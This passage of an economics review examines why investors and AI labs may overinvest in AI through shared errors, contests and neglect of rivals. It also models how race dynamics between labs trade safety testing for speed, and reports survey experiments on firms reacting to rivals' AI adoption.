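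Investors don't see what the founders know, but they see how many companies the founders start. If the technology's true profitability is θ, the number of startups tells investors

z = θ + bε

Investors understand that a rush of startups might reflect either a good technology or a shared error, but they can't tell which. So they sensibly pay somewhat more for shares whenever they see a rush. A positive shared error, ε, therefore raises startup activity, share prices and later investment.

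A founder who hears good news from the common source knows that other founders heard it too, and can anticipate that many of them will start companies and that investors will be impressed. Even if the news is wrong, it predicts a high share price, so she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

The model's equations show how large this effect can be. Suppose all sources of information, including the investors' own and everyone's prior beliefs, are equally reliable, and founders' decisions depend equally on true profitability and on investors' later judgment of it. If investors learned nothing from the number of startups, founders would give their private and common sources equal weight. Because investors do learn from it, the weight on the common source rises from 50% to about 64%. The error in the common source then affects startup activity more, and the precision of what investors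 learn from that activity falls by nearly two-fifths.

In an earlier version of the paper, published in 2007, Angeletos and colleagues conclude that investment in such a market reacts too little to a technology's real prospects and too much to noise. By noise they mean correlated errors in people's judgments of profitability, which amount to correlated beliefs. The effect is strongest when uncertainty is high, people disagree, and they have a lot to learn from each other. These conditions fit AI well, and labs also raise private money for years before they sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did.

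The model fits AI less well in one respect. It assumes many founders, each too small to influence what investors think about the technology, whereas AI has a handful of leading labs, and investors may change their view of the whole industry when one of them announces an enormous data center. That possibility gives a leading lab another reason to spend conspicuously, which the model leaves out.

Angeletos and colleagues propose that governments "lean against the wind" by taxing startups when share prices are high and subsidizing them when prices are low. A government could do this using only public share prices, without knowing whether a boom was justified. Their theory also implies that companies that went public in a wave should do badly if a shared error caused the wave. Researchers could check this later, even though nobody could have detected the error at the time.

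### Forgetting that rivals are building too

Firms in a contest overinvest because they respond to their rivals, but firms can also overinvest because they pay too little attention to what their rivals are doing. Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain and ore, in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*. When earnings were high, used ships became expensive and owners invested heavily in new ones. The returns that followed were predictably low.

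Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two errors. Shipowners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will add in response. Greenwood and Hanson report in a 2013 working paper that both errors are needed to explain the evidence.

Firms can lose money on an otherwise profitable investment if they underestimate how much their rivals will build. Suppose five firms build data centers at a cost of 40 per unit of computing capacity, and the income from each unit is 100 minus the total number of units. If each firm correctly foresees what the others will build, each builds 10 units. The total is 50, so each unit brings in 50 and earns a profit of 10. Now suppose each firm expects its rivals to build only half of what they actually build. Each then builds 15 units, expecting an income of 55 and a profit of 15 per unit. But the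 total is 75, so each unit brings in only 25, and the firms lose 15 per unit.

The firms in this example estimated demand correctly. If they also overestimate demand, expecting income per unit to be 120 minus the total, each builds 20 units. The total reaches 100 and income falls to zero. With the demand error alone, they would have built about 67 units in total and lost less than 7 on each. Combined errors like these may explain why Greenwood and Hanson find that modest errors in expectations can cause dramatic swings in prices.

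A firm can know its rivals' budgets and still leave them out when it estimates what it will be able to charge for computing power in three years. Hyperscalers could therefore neglect competition even though they publish their capital expenditure and journalists compare the figures every quarter. Internal forecasts could settle whether they do. A firm that neglects competition would assume that prices hold up while the whole industry expands, whereas a firm in a contest would expect prices to fall and build anyway for fear of losing.

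### When the capital outlasts the optimism

In the theories discussed so far, overinvestment wastes money. Caballero describes a case in which it permanently changes the economy, even though the belief behind it was wrong.

The model starts from the market value of installed capital relative to the cost of replacing it, written q. Capital grows at the rate

ψ log q − δ

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. In Caballero's illustrative example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5% a year, so capital stays constant when q is about 1.13 and grows when q is higher.

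The economy can settle at either of two levels of capital, 1.15 or 1.53. The higher level can sustain itself because AI capital performs tasks that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving lowers the long-run interest rate, from about 3.0% to 2.6% in the example, and at the lower rate they are content to hold more capital. Once capital passes a threshold of 1.28, it can keep growing to 1.53 without anyone being overoptimistic. If optimism fades before capital reaches that threshold, capital shrinks back to 1.15.

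Investors who judge returns correctly never start the journey. At the lower level of capital, the correct price is one that keeps the economy where it is. Something has to push q up for a while, and in the model it is a belief that AI capital earns an extra return, x, which it does not in fact earn. Investors notice over time that the extra return isn't arriving, and their belief fades according to

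x(t) = x(0)/(1 + ht)

where h is their initial speed of learning.

Even strong optimism won't move the economy to the higher level if it fades before capital reaches the threshold. In Caballero's example, investors start out believing in an extra return of 5 percentage points a year, about 17 times the minimum optimism needed to make the higher level reachable. When this belief fades slowly (h = 0.05), it is still 4 points after five years, and the economy crosses the threshold. When it fades quickly (h = 1), it halves in the first year and is below 1 point after five, and the economy falls short. Capital needs at least four years to reach the threshold, even at the fastest growth the example allows.

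Valuations fall in both cases. Once the economy settles, q is back at 1.13 whether capital has reached 1.53 or returned to 1.15. A crash in AI shares would therefore not by itself show that the boom had added no lasting capital. Investors lose from the mistake, through low returns and the consumption they gave up, while wages never drop below their starting level. Caballero quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the construction of the late 1920s had enormously enriched the world, although some of it was ill-judged.

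The mistaken belief can be a reasonable one. In a June 2026 version, Caballero described investors as extrapolating, because they price capital as if their current estimate of the extra return were permanent. The July revision calls them Bayesian, meaning they update their estimates correctly as evidence comes in, and suggests the same path could be an unlucky outcome of a reasonable gamble. Both versions use the same formula for the fading belief. So the lasting effect depends on investors turning out to be wrong, and it doesn't matter much whether their belief was reasonable at the time.

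Three of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The model assumes that all investors hold the same belief, so it shows the effects of correlated optimism but not its causes. It also assumes that capital loses 5% of its value a year, which means it takes about 14 years to lose half. AI chips probably lose half their value much sooner, though buildings and power lines last longer. Finally, it assumes that investors learn at a pace that doesn't depend on how much they build. But building larger systems is one of the main ways to find out whether they are profitable, so investors in a faster boom may also be disappointed sooner.

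### Mistaken optimism and real capability

Caballero's model concerns capital and wages and has no measure of AI capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to capabilities that require a lot of computing power and research. Chips still work after their owners' share prices crash, and the lessons labs learned from large training runs remain.

Suppose a capability will arrive once labs have spent a total of 1,000. At an ordinary pace of 100 a year, this takes ten years. Overoptimistic investors raise spending to 250 a year, and when they are disappointed, it falls to 50 a year. If the boom lasts three years, labs spend 750 during it and the remaining 250 over the next five years, so the capability arrives after eight years instead of ten. If the boom lasts only one year, the capability arrives after sixteen. A boom of two and a half years leaves the arrival date unchanged, and a boom of four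 years would deliver the capability before any crash.

In the three-year case, the investors' mistake leaves people two fewer years to prepare for the capability. They would also have to keep preparing through five years when the crash made it look as if there was no hurry.

The arithmetic is crude, since progress doesn't depend on total spending alone and some of the money goes to serving existing customers. A crash might set progress back less than this estimate suggests, because the forced sales that ruin lenders in *The AI investment race* would make chips cheaper for any lab that still had money. It could also do more damage if experienced teams broke up.

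The date of arrival is the same whether the extra 150 a year came from copied beliefs, a contest or the fear of being left behind. The cause matters when share prices fall, because the models then imply different changes in investment, as the table shows. Some of the predictions come directly from the papers, and others follow from the mechanisms the papers describe.

| Model | Why firms or investors spend too much | What to expect when share prices fall |
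|---|---|---|
| Simple contest | Each tries to win a prize that only one can have | Spending continues unless the prize looks smaller or firms can't raise money |
| *The AI investment race* | The same, with early commitments, debt and circular financing | Forced sales of hardware deepen the bust, and one firm's failure can spread to others |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | They fear being poorer than their peers | The pressure eases as peers become poorer, so investors retreat together |
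| Pástor and Veronesi | They don't; the evidence justified the prices | Investment falls as far as the new evidence warrants |
| Angeletos and colleagues | Founders and investors amplify a shared error | Fewer companies start, investors read this as bad news, and prices fall further |
| Greenwood and Hanson | They expect high demand to last and overlook rivals' building | Firms cut back too far, and those that keep investing earn high returns |
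| Caballero | They believe in an extra return that doesn't exist | If capital has passed the threshold, it keeps growing; if not, it shrinks back |

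## Theory: how expectations change safety effort in a race

Expectations affect how carefully labs work as well as how much they spend. A lab can test for another month with little risk of being overtaken if its nearest rival is a year behind, but in a close race that delay could lose it the lead. The more valuable the lab thinks the lead is, the more reason it has to skip the extra testing.

### An illustration with two labs

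Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a level of haste between 0 and 1. A lab's haste is also the chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total haste, so a lab at 0.3 beats a rival at 0.1 three times out of four. The winner gains V if nothing goes wrong, and a disaster costs both labs D, whichever of them caused it. A lab with haste x, facing a rival with haste y, expects to gain

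[x(1 − x)V − x²D − y²D] / (x + y)

Each lab chooses the haste that makes its own expected gain as large as possible. They settle where neither can do better by changing, which is at

x = V/(3V + 2D)

With V = D = 1, the risk of disaster is 20%. If both labs come to believe that V = 2, the risk rises to 25%, even though the technology is the same. If they are wrong and the prize is still 1, their extra haste lowers each lab's true expected gain from 0.2 to 0.125.

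If both labs also come to believe that D = 2, the risk returns to 20%, because haste depends only on the ratio of D to V. Shared optimism about the prize shortens safety work, but believing that a disaster would be proportionally worse can offset this effect. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon outperform human scientists may expect both a larger prize and a worse disaster, while someone convinced only that AI will be very profitable has no such reason to slow down.

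Optimism can also affect a lab that doesn't share it. If only one lab believes that V = 2, and each can foresee the other's choice, the optimist chooses 24% and the other lab moves from 20% to 21%. The other lab speeds up slightly because a win by the optimist has become more dangerous. In the simple spending contest, by contrast, an overconfident firm made its rivals cut back.

These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out when the prize will arrive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compares races for a close prize with races for a very distant one. Suppose the prize is close and skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster from skipping them is between 33% and 78%, the group would be better off if everyone were careful, but careless development still prevails. When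 the prize is distant, firms care more about their current products, and when the risk of disaster is low they may even be more cautious than is good for the group. Labs that wrongly believe the prize is near could therefore become careless even if they judge its size correctly.

### Does fear of disaster slow labs down?

In the two-lab example, fear slows the labs because each can lower the risk by being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that a catastrophe shared by all players cancels out of their decisions, so even an enormous one would not deter them from racing. The same would be true in the two-lab example if disaster were equally likely regardless of which lab won or how careful it had been. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a lab's own precautions would reduce the risk much.

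Even when precautions work, a lab has too little reason to take them if other people bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. If the labs chose a single pace to maximize their joint profit, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. In the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, while coordinated labs take 69 months with a 6% risk.

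Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that labs would choose that speed. The results show how competition could produce such a large gap, but they are not evidence that real labs face a 75% risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more support to the idea that fear can restrain a race. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, but pausing to let safety research catch up is. Between these levels, either outcome can be stable, so two labs that agree about the danger might race only because each expects the other to. A copied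 belief about rivals' intentions could therefore matter as much as a copied belief about AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models competition between countries. Cooperation in this model is similarly more stable when countries think the downsides of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. However, people may not weigh the danger as these models assume. In a simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition rather than the level of risk.

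### Knowing how close rivals are

Better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from zero, where a team doesn't care who wins, to full, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

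Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. The leader sets its safety level at 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. A leader ahead by 1 or more could take every precaution and still win.

When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

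| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that has no idea where it stands in the race can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and with only two teams, that would rarely happen. A team that knows it is weak also knows it has little chance of winning safely. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products, so they know much more about where they stand.

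Enmity depends partly on what labs believe. If labs adopt from one another the belief that the losers will be wiped out, each minds losing more, and the race becomes more dangerous even if nobody has changed their mind about what AI can do.

The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by making a team's chance of winning

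1/(1 + e^(−mL))

where L is its lead after subtracting safety effort from capability, and m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so there is little point in skimping on safety to get it. When m is 6, the same lead gives a 65% chance. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above about 6, and safer below that. When capabilities are public, some teams learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, and others learn that they are nearly level. As luck becomes more important, the nearly level teams have less reason to cut corners.

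Labs' beliefs about m may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about the prize. A lab that thinks a three-month lead will become permanent, perhaps because it expects AI to take over AI research, has a strong reason to hurry. If labs copied this belief from one another and it was wrong, they would cut safety work to win leads that didn't last.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of beliefs with earlier arms races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By the time it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States might have built missiles anyway. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, four years after discovering the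 error. Accurate information can also start a race. The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

Fudenberg and Koh find that openness can help firms slow down together. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* model leaves out this benefit because its teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterward. Openness is therefore more likely to help while labs can still adjust their pace, and more likely to hurt in a final sprint, when they no longer can.

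### More labs, and labs that promise to be careful

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average.

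Extending the two-lab example to more labs shows why they don't quit a race they expect to lose. With n labs and V = D = 1, each chooses a haste of (n − 1)/(3n − 1). Three labs choose 25%, and each expects to break even. Four choose 27%, and each expects to lose 0.09. If one of the four quits, the others slow down to 25%, but the lab that quit expects to lose 0.25, because it has no chance at the prize and still suffers if another lab causes a disaster. A lab's leaders therefore have a reason to keep building something they think is a bad bet. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms may as well take part and hope to win, because a catastrophe would affect them anyway. A lab may therefore race without being optimistic, just as a fund manager may buy AI shares only to keep up with other investors.

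Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to be careful. In the two-lab example with V = D = 1, if one lab commits to a haste of 10%, the other does best at about 15%, and the overall risk falls from 20% to 13%. The careful lab wins only 39% of the time, but its expected gain rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, because a disaster is less likely. Its rival's expected gain rises much more. The commitment has to be credible because, once the rival has slowed to 15%, the careful lab would do better by going back up to 18%.

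Gan is less optimistic about one lab acting alone. In Gan's model, if one lab pulls back slightly, the others can speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway. If it pulls back further, the others slow down, but only part of the way, so acting alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

Trust matters most if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but suspect that the other may never stop. If they have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, they will probably both stop. If firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each can prove its good faith, but each is also tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind,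 and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Rewards for safety

Companies usually have commercial reasons to sell safe products, although racing models can make safety look like nothing but an expense. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that customers avoid products they know are dangerous, and that a company that causes harm can lose its reputation, face lawsuits and bring regulation on its whole industry. A company that expects to be in business for a long time should take these risks into account. Its staff and investors may also not want to hurt people.

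In the two-lab example, suppose the lab that causes a disaster also loses F, in fines or lost customers. Each lab's haste becomes

V/(3V + 2D + 3F)

When both labs believed that V = 2 and D = 1, the risk was 25%. A penalty of F = 0.67 brings it back to 20%, as would raising the shared loss D from 1 to 2. The penalty works better because a lab can avoid it entirely by letting its rival win.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think these incentives are weaker for AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. Liability is also limited in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it owns and may not survive to pay anything.

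Askell and colleagues also question how much being first is worth. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If labs overestimate the value of being first, better information could slow them down without any new law. One remedy Askell and colleagues propose is correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

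*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out how much liability a single AI developer should face. If its customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company receives only a quarter of the benefit of its product, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would discourage it from releasing products that do more good than harm.

With two developers, even well-chosen liability may not prevent a rushed release. Suppose a lab that releases a model untested expects to pay 10 more in damages than it earns at first, but a head start over its rival is worth 7 later. If the rival waits, rushing would cost the lab 3 overall, so it waits too. If both rush, they split the market and each loses only 5. Waiting while the rival rushes would cost the lab 7, so rushing leaves it 2 better off. Each lab therefore rushes only if it expects the other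 to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

They find that such races are more likely when the labs' technologies are similar, because a head start helps a lab only if both products turn out to be safe, and similar products are more likely to be safe together. Copying each other's methods could therefore shorten testing even if the labs formed their beliefs independently. When tests are unreliable, though, similarity can make races less likely, because each lab would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens.

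Regulation can also reward safety, but labs may use part of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that such audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

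### What a bust would do

If investors lost faith in AI, labs would have less money for computing power, and the preparation window would probably lengthen. They would also have less money for safety. Suppose a capability will arrive once a lab has spent 1,800 on developing it. The lab spends 900 a year on development and 100 on safety, so it gets there in two years, having spent 200 on safety. Then a bust halves its budget to 500. What happens next depends on how the lab divides the smaller budget:

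| Yearly safety budget after the bust | Years until the capability arrives | Total spent on safety by then |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Halved to 50, like the rest of the budget | 4 | 200 |
| Cut to 20 | 3.75 | 75 |

A lab that cuts safety deeply gets almost twice as long to prepare but still does less than half as much safety work. A lab trying to save money may well make such cuts, because customers notice a weaker product sooner than they would notice a smaller safety team.

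Some safety work depends less on the labs' budgets. Gan assumes that half of what labs normally learn about safety requires no dedicated computing power. University researchers and government agencies would also gain from the extra years, provided their funding didn't depend on the boom.

A bust would also change labs' incentives. If their estimate of V fell from 2 to 1, the risk in the two-lab example would fall from 25% to 20%. But people who decide that AI was overhyped may decide the same about its dangers. If the labs' estimates of V and D both fell from 2 to 1, the labs would be as hasty as before. Governments might also lose interest in regulating a technology that seemed to have failed.

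Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the chance of disaster when it arrives depends on market structure. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both safety and speed. By the same logic, a funding bust that left a few struggling labs could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. In a crowded market, the same loss of funding could delay AGI and make it safer. A bust might also drive some labs out of business or into mergers, which would reduce the pressure on the rest.

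The most dangerous time might be just before a lab fails. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are more willing to slow down when they care more about future profits. A lab with six months of cash left has little reason to care about profits in five years, and a company going bankrupt has little to lose in a lawsuit. If an early release might attract new investors, the lab's managers could skip safety tests.

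## Experiments on copying rivals and taking risks in a race

In laboratory experiments on information cascades, people copy one another, but less often than would be good for them. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had participants guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one draw from the urn, knew the earlier guesses and earned money for a correct answer. If the first few guesses agreed, later participants did best to repeat them, whatever they had drawn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

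*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this type. Participants who would have done better to follow others usually stuck with their own draw. On average, they abandoned it only if the odds that it was misleading were above two to one, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that participants earned 53% of what they could have earned in these situations, which is little better than guessing.

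Part of this apparent stubbornness came from Weizsäcker's method, which estimated the reliability of the draws from the data even though the participants already knew the true figures. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) demonstrated the problem by simulating players who judged the evidence correctly and made only occasional random mistakes. These players followed others 88% of the time when they should have, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at only 61%.

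Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true figures to analyze 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. People followed others in 60% of the cases where that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They followed their own draw in 92% of the cases where it pointed to the better choice. Their mistakes reduced their earnings fairly little, because they tended to make them when the two options were almost equally good. When copying was the better choice, they earned 87% of what they could have earned, and when it was not, they earned 93%.

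This stubbornness helps everyone who decides later. Suppose that in the data center example, a firm that finds the evidence evenly balanced trusts its own research instead of flipping a coin, and later firms know this. They can then infer two favorable findings from two decisions to build. The industry ends up making the right choice 84% of the time instead of 75%, and the chance that ten firms in a row get it wrong falls from 19.5% to 9%.

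These experiments leave out prices, which investors can also learn from. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested finance professionals in a simulated market where the price responded to each trade. The professionals seldom herded, as Avery and Zemsky's theory predicts. They herded more when they were also unsure whether anything had happened to affect the asset's value, though less than the theory implies.

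Participants in these experiments also have no careers to protect and lose nothing when someone else guesses correctly. If companies copy each other more than the participants did, fear for their reputations or of their competitors may be the reason.

### Telling firms what their rivals invest

In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment inside a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission to test whether companies respond to each other's AI investment. They analyzed answers from 3,316 industry, construction, trade and services firms in twelve EU countries. More than half of the firms had fewer than 15 workers. A senior executive, such as the general manager or financial director, answered for each firm.

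In the survey, executives first estimated what share of similar firms (those of about the same size in the same sector) had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy together. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the actual shares, calculated from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, all the firms forecast what share of similar firms would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what percentage of their own investment they would spend on AI.

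Most firms underestimated how many of their rivals had invested in AI. On average, they guessed about 16% for similar domestic firms, which was 14 percentage points too low, and about 21% for firms in Germany, France and Italy, which was 7 points too low. The shares used for comparison were also estimates, and one of them came from only three firms, but random error in these figures would not explain why most firms' guesses were too low.

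The firms' errors were correlated, with most in the same direction. In every country, firms also thought Germany, France and Italy were ahead of them, which was wrong in about half of the countries. Baumann and colleagues did not trace where these beliefs came from. News coverage of AI in the largest economies could have misled firms in the same way without any firm copying another.

Firms gave the figures they received a weight of about 35% and their own earlier guess a weight of 65%. A firm that had guessed 10% and then learned that the figure was 30% would revise its estimate to 17%. This was enough to change their forecasts. Informed firms expected 27.9% of similar domestic firms to invest in AI over the next year, while uninformed firms expected 23.6%.

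The information also raised firms' own planned AI spending by about a fifth. Informed firms expected to spend 10.13% of their investment on AI, compared with 8.33% for uninformed firms. The increase came mainly from firms that had underestimated their rivals the most. The two groups had used AI at almost the same rate before the experiment, so it is unlikely that the informed firms were already keener on AI.

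Baumann and colleagues measured how strongly plans respond to expectations by comparing firms that had started with similar mistakes. Suppose two firms both think 10% of their rivals have invested in AI, when the true figure is 30%. One of them learns the true figure, raises its forecast of rivals' investment by 8 percentage points more than the other firm, and plans to spend 4 percentage points more of its budget on AI. The response is 4/8, or 0.5. Across all the firms, the estimated response was 0.57 for domestic rivals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.90.

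The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.22, not significantly different from zero. Every informed firm received the domestic and foreign figures together, so the researchers could separate their effects only because some firms were more wrong about one than the other. If the response to foreign firms is really zero, a rough calculation gives a smaller domestic response of about 0.42 (1.8/4.3), since the information raised domestic forecasts by 4.3 points and planned AI spending by 1.8.

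The experiment by Baumann and colleagues gives good evidence that firms react to their rivals, but not that these reactions build on each other. The 0.57 estimate relates how many rivals a firm expects to invest in AI at all to how much of its own budget it will spend on AI. Because these are different quantities, 0.57 is not the strength of a feedback loop, in which one firm's extra investment would lead its rivals to invest 0.57 times as much, their rivals would respond in turn, and the total would come to 2.3 times the original amount. When the researchers looked at whether higher expectations made firms more likely to invest anything, the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

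### Why Italian firms responded to robots but not to AI

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a different result. In *The Innovation Race* (2025, revised February 2026), Cullen, Faia and colleagues used a Bank of Italy survey to ask roughly 3,000 firms what share of similar firms used AI or robots. They then told half of the firms the actual share and asked all of them which technologies they intended to use by 2027.

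These firms were even less accurate, underestimating their rivals' use of the technologies by 24.6 points on average. Only about 5% of them noticeably overestimated it. The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no significant effect on plans to use AI, with estimated effects of 2.1 points for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, and −0.2 points for generative AI, which produces text and images.

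The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Cullen and colleagues could not rule out an increase of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI or 5.1 points for generative AI, so they may have missed a modest effect. Their analysis also measured only whether a firm planned to use AI. It grouped experimental, limited and extensive use together, so it would have missed a firm that decided to use AI more heavily. About half of the uninformed Italian firms already planned to use each kind of AI. The clear result in the later experiment concerned how much firms would spend on AI, and neither experiment found a significant effect on whether firms would invest in it at all.

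The information firms received may also have led them to favor robots. The Italian firms received a single figure for the share of rivals using AI or robots, while the European firms received figures about AI alone. For example, Italian metal and engineering firms with at least 50 employees learned that 59% of similar firms used at least one of these technologies or planned to by the end of 2024. Robots are common in that industry, so a manager could reasonably have taken the figure as news about robots.

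Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI's novelty may also have mattered. Most Italian firms that used robots used them extensively, while most of those that used AI were still experimenting. Learning that a rival has automated its factory is more alarming than learning that it is experimenting with AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, firms will probably react more strongly to rivals' AI use as the technology matures. The timing of the two experiments fits this prediction, since the Italian survey was in the spring of 2025 and the European one was at the end of that year. But the surveys differed in many other ways, so the timing alone can't confirm it.

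In the Italian experiment, among firms that received no information, those that expected more of their rivals to adopt the technologies were more likely to plan to use AI themselves. But when the researchers raised firms' expectations, the firms' AI plans did not detectably change, so the correlation may not mean that firms were following their rivals. An executive who is enthusiastic about technology may both expect other firms to adopt AI and want to adopt it, without one causing the other. The same could be true of a lab whose budget and forecasts rise along with those of its rivals.

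### Learning from rivals or fearing them

A firm that discovers its rivals are investing in AI has two reasons to invest more. It may infer that AI is more useful than it thought, or it may fear losing customers to firms that use it. Only the first reason spreads a belief about AI, while a firm that acts out of fear is more like a contestant.

Both research teams tried to separate learning from fear of competitors by comparing different kinds of markets. A monopolist can learn from firms in other markets but has no competitors to fear. If fear drives the response, the response should be stronger where many firms compete than where a few dominate. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern: the response was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones. Smaller firms, which probably face more competition, also responded about twice as strongly as larger ones.

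These differences are weak evidence. Dividing the firms into groups made the estimates much less precise, and in several groups the information had too little effect on expectations for the method to work well. The gap between 0.80 and 0.42 is well within the margin of error. In the Italian experiment, the response for robots was slightly stronger in more concentrated markets (0.73, compared with 0.57) and among firms with higher profit margins. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of competitors drove the response, but these differences were not significant either.

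The lack of response to foreign firms may be more informative, because it favors fear of losing customers over learning as the explanation. A firm trying to learn whether AI works should care about similar firms in other countries, since an AI tool that speeds up invoicing in Lyon should do much the same in Lisbon. A firm worried about losing customers should care mainly about its competitors, which are usually domestic. However, Baumann and colleagues point out that firms may also learn less from foreign firms because those firms operate under different institutions and business practices.

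Researchers could run a cleaner test by telling firms why their rivals had adopted AI. If a government had given AI tools to randomly chosen rivals, their use of the tools would not show whether they thought AI was worth the money, but they would be just as threatening as if they had bought the tools themselves. A firm that responded to this news would be acting out of fear of its competitors. Researchers could also tell firms about AI adoption by similar companies in the same country that serve a different local market, which would give them evidence of AI's value without a competitive threat.

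### From companies that use AI to companies that build it

The response of 0.57 can't be applied to AI labs, even as a rough guide, because the firms in both surveys buy AI and most of them are small. A lab deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a data center has far more staff to study the question and can test the technology itself, so it may have less to learn from its rivals' decisions. It may also have more to fear from those decisions if it expects only a few labs to survive.

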